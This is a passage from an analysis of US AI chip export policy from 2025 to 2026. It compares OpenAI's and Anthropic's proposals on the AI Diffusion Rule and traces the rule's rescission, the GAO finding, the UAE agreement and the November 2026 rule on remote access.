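Tighter controls can also encourage smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 2024 to 2025, and attributes part of the rise to changes in export controls. It cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, while the H20 restriction that Anthropic had wanted was in force. That is much less than the $16 billion of H20 orders, so the restriction probably still reduced China's supply.

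Nvidia's position changed on 3 December 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he regretfully believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first public acknowledgement of something he had long denied. Huang also said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Nvidia had therefore mocked Anthropic's stories while Huang knew of a serious investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

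Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, maintained that he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, reported that two days earlier Huang had told House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". Huang wrote to the Senate only that he "did not believe" it was doing so, which concedes less than Hanson's headline suggests. He did not estimate the number of chips, and his testimony does not settle whether country caps would have stopped them.

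### Comparing the two companies

The press presented OpenAI's and Anthropic's submissions together, though the companies were not responding to each other. Fortune, for example, covered them with Google's and Microsoft's after OSTP's deadline. The table includes what Anthropic added in April.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Default for an unaligned country | Unclear, if it has no record of diversion and makes no commitment | Tier 2, as in the January rule |
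| Test for moving up | Commitment to democratic AI and better control of diversion | Secure data centres and strong technology controls, possibly with a government-to-government agreement |
| Caps | None in Tier 1 and, read literally, none in Tier 2 | Keep them, with more chips for countries that pass the test |
| Small orders | No proposal | Lower the no-licence threshold |
| Chips for China | Keep the controls and perhaps extend them to inference chips | Keep the controls and include the H20 |
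| Model weights | Safeguards at data centres | Export restrictions on certain weights |

Both plans keep three tiers, let countries move up and maintain strict controls on China. They disagree about ordinary Tier 2 countries with no history of smuggling. OpenAI would have let Poland buy chips without a cap immediately, whereas Anthropic would have kept the cap until Poland showed its security was good enough. India could have moved up under Anthropic's plan without endorsing a list of American political principles.

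OpenAI's test was mainly political and Anthropic's was mainly about security, but the two overlapped. OpenAI attached security terms to its first tier, and Anthropic's agreements would have required countries to keep their companies away from the Chinese military, which is as much a matter of political alignment as of security. Still, officials can inspect a data centre more easily than they can judge a government's commitment to freedom.

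Whether caps are worthwhile depends on how far one trusts those inspections. OpenAI was right to drop them if BIS can tell honest buyers from front companies, because a cap would then restrict only the honest ones. But if a buyer the size of Megaspeed can deceive its supplier and the government for years, a cap at least limits how many chips can leak through one country. The record since 2025 supports the more pessimistic view, though it does not show that the cap should have been 50,000 H100s, or the same for Iceland and India.

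### Anthropic's interest and later statements

Anthropic, like OpenAI, stood to gain from its own proposals. It told BIS that a shortage of chips was holding American labs back, and a limit on foreign orders would have left more chips for companies like Anthropic. Controls on China also handicap its Chinese competitors. Nvidia's accusation of manipulation therefore had some basis, although Nvidia was defending its own sales. Anthropic also had some interest in opposing the rule, because its investor Amazon runs one of the cloud businesses that the rule would have burdened.

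In a July 2025 statement, Anthropic welcomed much of the White House's AI Action Plan but objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Anthropic argued that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory speed, on which inference depends. The statement does not mention the country tiers.

They are also missing from the recommendations in Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 paper on competition with China. Anthropic asked for more enforcement money and for action against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. It cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not legally import. The law allows this because it covers chip sales but not remote access. Anthropic did not ask for a country cap, which would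 have limited the size of such data centres.

Anthropic urged the government to promote exports of American AI so that China could not gain "global footholds". Lehane had made much the same argument for OpenAI in March 2025. Anthropic also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. On those figures, Huawei could have supplied few of the countries that were denied American chips. But Anthropic argued that China could still export its older chips if smuggled and rented American ones met its needs at home.

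## What happened to the rule, and which proposals became policy?

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters would have had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. Commerce argued in its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (BIS, 2025), that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. It added that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", much as European officials had complained in January. Commerce promised a replacement but gave no date.

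BIS also issued guidance the same day warning companies about using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, and about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

Commerce published two versions of the press release. In a PDF dated 12 May, it wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission, and on the web page of 13 May that it had "announced" one. The law firm Akin Gump used "initiated" in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) and added on 16 May that BIS had published an updated release, so Commerce probably changed the wording afterwards. Neither version repealed the rule, because an American agency normally has to issue a new regulation to remove an existing one. Commerce took 18 months to do so.

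### Exports to allies and to China

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, for which OpenAI and Anthropic had sent submissions to OSTP. The administration wanted to export complete American systems, from chips to models and applications, to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. In an executive order the same day, the president directed Commerce to set up a programme to invite proposals for such packages from groups of companies and support the ones the government chose. This was close to Lehane's "winning diffusion", but it did not test countries' commitment to democracy. The plan also backed location checks on advanced chips, one of the hardware features OpenAI had suggested.

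Policy on China moved away from what both companies had asked for. The administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, when, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), it put new limits on certain companies' AI chips. In July it decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. On 8 December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the far more powerful H200.

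The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the H200 decision into effect in January 2026. According to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS would judge license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The seller has to show that the sale will not reduce supply for American customers, and the Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips, though according to the law firm Pillsbury, it can test a sample from each batch.

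The text in the Federal Register (2026) also limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to users in the United States. If a seller shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 100,000 to Chinese customers, twice the number of comparable chips that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland under its three-year cap. These sales still need licences, and the licence requirement for buyers headquartered in China remained in force in November 2026.

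### A withdrawn draft

On 26 February 2026 BIS sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. The draft, called "AI Action Plan Implementation", never became public. The best official guide to it is the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). In that agenda, BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule, rather than all of it, and write "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI securely abroad. BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, Chemical Facility Security News reported.

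### The rule that was still law

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the May announcement under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect and gives Congress a fast way to reject it.

GAO's general counsel answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, finding that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Congress could not yet review the planned repeal because Commerce had not completed it. But the policy of not enforcing the rule was final and applied to every exporter, so it counted as a rule itself, and Commerce had to submit it to Congress.

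Commerce had argued that it was only deciding how to use its enforcement staff. GAO accepts that defence when people's legal duties stay the same. It had let the Education Department suspend penalties on student-loan borrowers for a year without going to Congress, because the borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. Commerce, by contrast, was acting as though the Diffusion Rule's duties no longer existed. It had also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with calling it an internal matter.

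GAO could not order Commerce to act, so exporters had to judge for themselves the risk of relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule. A company that shipped 5,000 H100s to Poland without a licence, for example, would still have been breaking it.

The half-repeal also caused confusion about chip exports to Chinese companies. Since November 2023 BIS had required licences for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, including subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule then introduced a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could wonder whether the older requirement still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used this uncertainty to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries.

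The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. It added that legitimate data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice" (BIS, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) described the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. Commerce could have avoided that ambiguity by saying in May 2025 which older controls still applied. This was a different problem from the hoarding that Anthropic had warned a pause would cause.

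### An agreement with the UAE

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without licences. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the US and its commitment to preventing diversion (*News and Updates*, 2026). It also tied the approval to a cooperation framework the two governments signed in May 2025, under which the UAE promised to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

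This is an example of the government-to-government agreements Anthropic had proposed for risky countries, and its benefits go well beyond the doubled cap the Diffusion Rule offered. It also resolves the UAE's uncertain place in OpenAI's scheme, but on different grounds. BIS cited defence, security and investment, and included no condition on how the Emirati government uses AI on its own people.

### The November 2026 rule

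The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout the rule, following an executive order.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributed the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan that they had never seen such a case. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving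 Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was not serving as chief executive at the time.

BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps and the no-licence threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS also removed the control on model weights. It kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) exception, which helps companies send controlled chips abroad for production work. OpenAI had named this exception in its March submission. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

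BIS was still interested in models after the weights control was removed. In a letter that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) analysed in June 2026, BIS treated access to a model through an application programming interface as a controlled release, which went further than the Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown pointed out that BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions.

BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for chips going to arms-embargoed countries and to others on its lists of national-security and missile concerns. It then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considered the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

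After the change, the Brazilian cloud company described earlier has no yearly allowance and needs a licence for its first H100. However, other Brazilian buyers can no longer use up a national cap before it orders. The location does not trigger a licence requirement for an American cloud company building in Brazil, provided that the exporter meets reporting requirements. Poland and India are not on any of the lists, so buyers there face no licence requirement based on their country.

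BIS now considers a country's risk of diversion, whereas OpenAI's proposal would have required a history of failing to prevent it. The BIS test makes Singapore easier to classify, since officials don't have to decide whether a prosecution shows failure or good policing. The exclusion for American companies is less convincing as a security measure. The accused in the Supermicro case worked for an American company, so having headquarters in the United States doesn't guarantee that a company's chips stay where they should.

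BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. BIS has now restricted such rentals by controlling the chips that go into data centres. Anyone who ships them needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. If a data centre exceeds that limit later, its owner or operator needs the licence.

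Each H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, a cluster of that size would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so BIS has set the limit far below what frontier training requires. The low limit makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals. BIS also adds together data centres that share work over a network.

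A Chinese company may still be able to get around the threshold by renting chips in separate data centres. It could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected facilities, 7,000 in total, and stay below the threshold in every one. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for inference, where each facility can serve different customers.

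BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban large rentals outright. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those choosing products for online shoppers or posts for social-media users. An inspector would need to know what the chips are running, because the same cluster could recommend videos one week and train a language model the next.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system.

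### What each company asked for, and what happened

The table compares the March and April 2025 requests with policy at the start of December 2026. A match does not show that a company caused the outcome.

| Request | Company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| End the country caps | OpenAI | Adopted |
| Admit countries to the top tier for committing to democratic AI | OpenAI | Not adopted; the tiers are gone |
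| Reserve tighter treatment for countries with diversion problems | OpenAI | Largely adopted, but based on risk, not past failures |
| Keep the manufacturing exception | OpenAI | Adopted |
| Coordinate global bans on Chinese AI infrastructure | OpenAI | Warnings about Huawei chips, but no global ban |
| Perhaps extend controls on China to inference chips | OpenAI | Adopted for the H20 in April 2025, then reversed |
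| Keep the rule in force while revising it | Anthropic | Rejected within two weeks of the April comment |
| Control the H20 | Anthropic | Adopted in April 2025, then reversed |
| Lower the no-licence threshold | Anthropic | Overtaken: no allowance for non-American buyers in the five countries, no limit in most allied ones |
| Require agreements with countries at high risk of smuggling | Anthropic | One with the UAE; no general requirement |
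| Restrict Chinese companies' remote access | Anthropic | Adopted above 12 million TPP, through licences instead of agreements |
| Restrict exports of certain model weights | Anthropic | BIS removed the existing control without ever enforcing it |
| Give BIS more money for enforcement | Anthropic | Anthropic was still asking for more in May 2026 |

The caps were dropped, as OpenAI wanted, but Microsoft and the chip industry had also opposed them, and the Trump administration had its own reasons to discard a Biden rule. Anthropic's request on remote access was met after 18 months of further reports about Chinese companies renting chips abroad. Both companies had worried about diversion, but so had BIS when it wrote the rule.

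Requests that only one company made would be better evidence of influence. OpenAI's most distinctive proposal was the democratic test, which the administration did not adopt. Anthropic's was the 50,000-chip threshold for government-to-government agreements, but under the November rule, an American cloud company can exceed that number in Malaysia without such an agreement.
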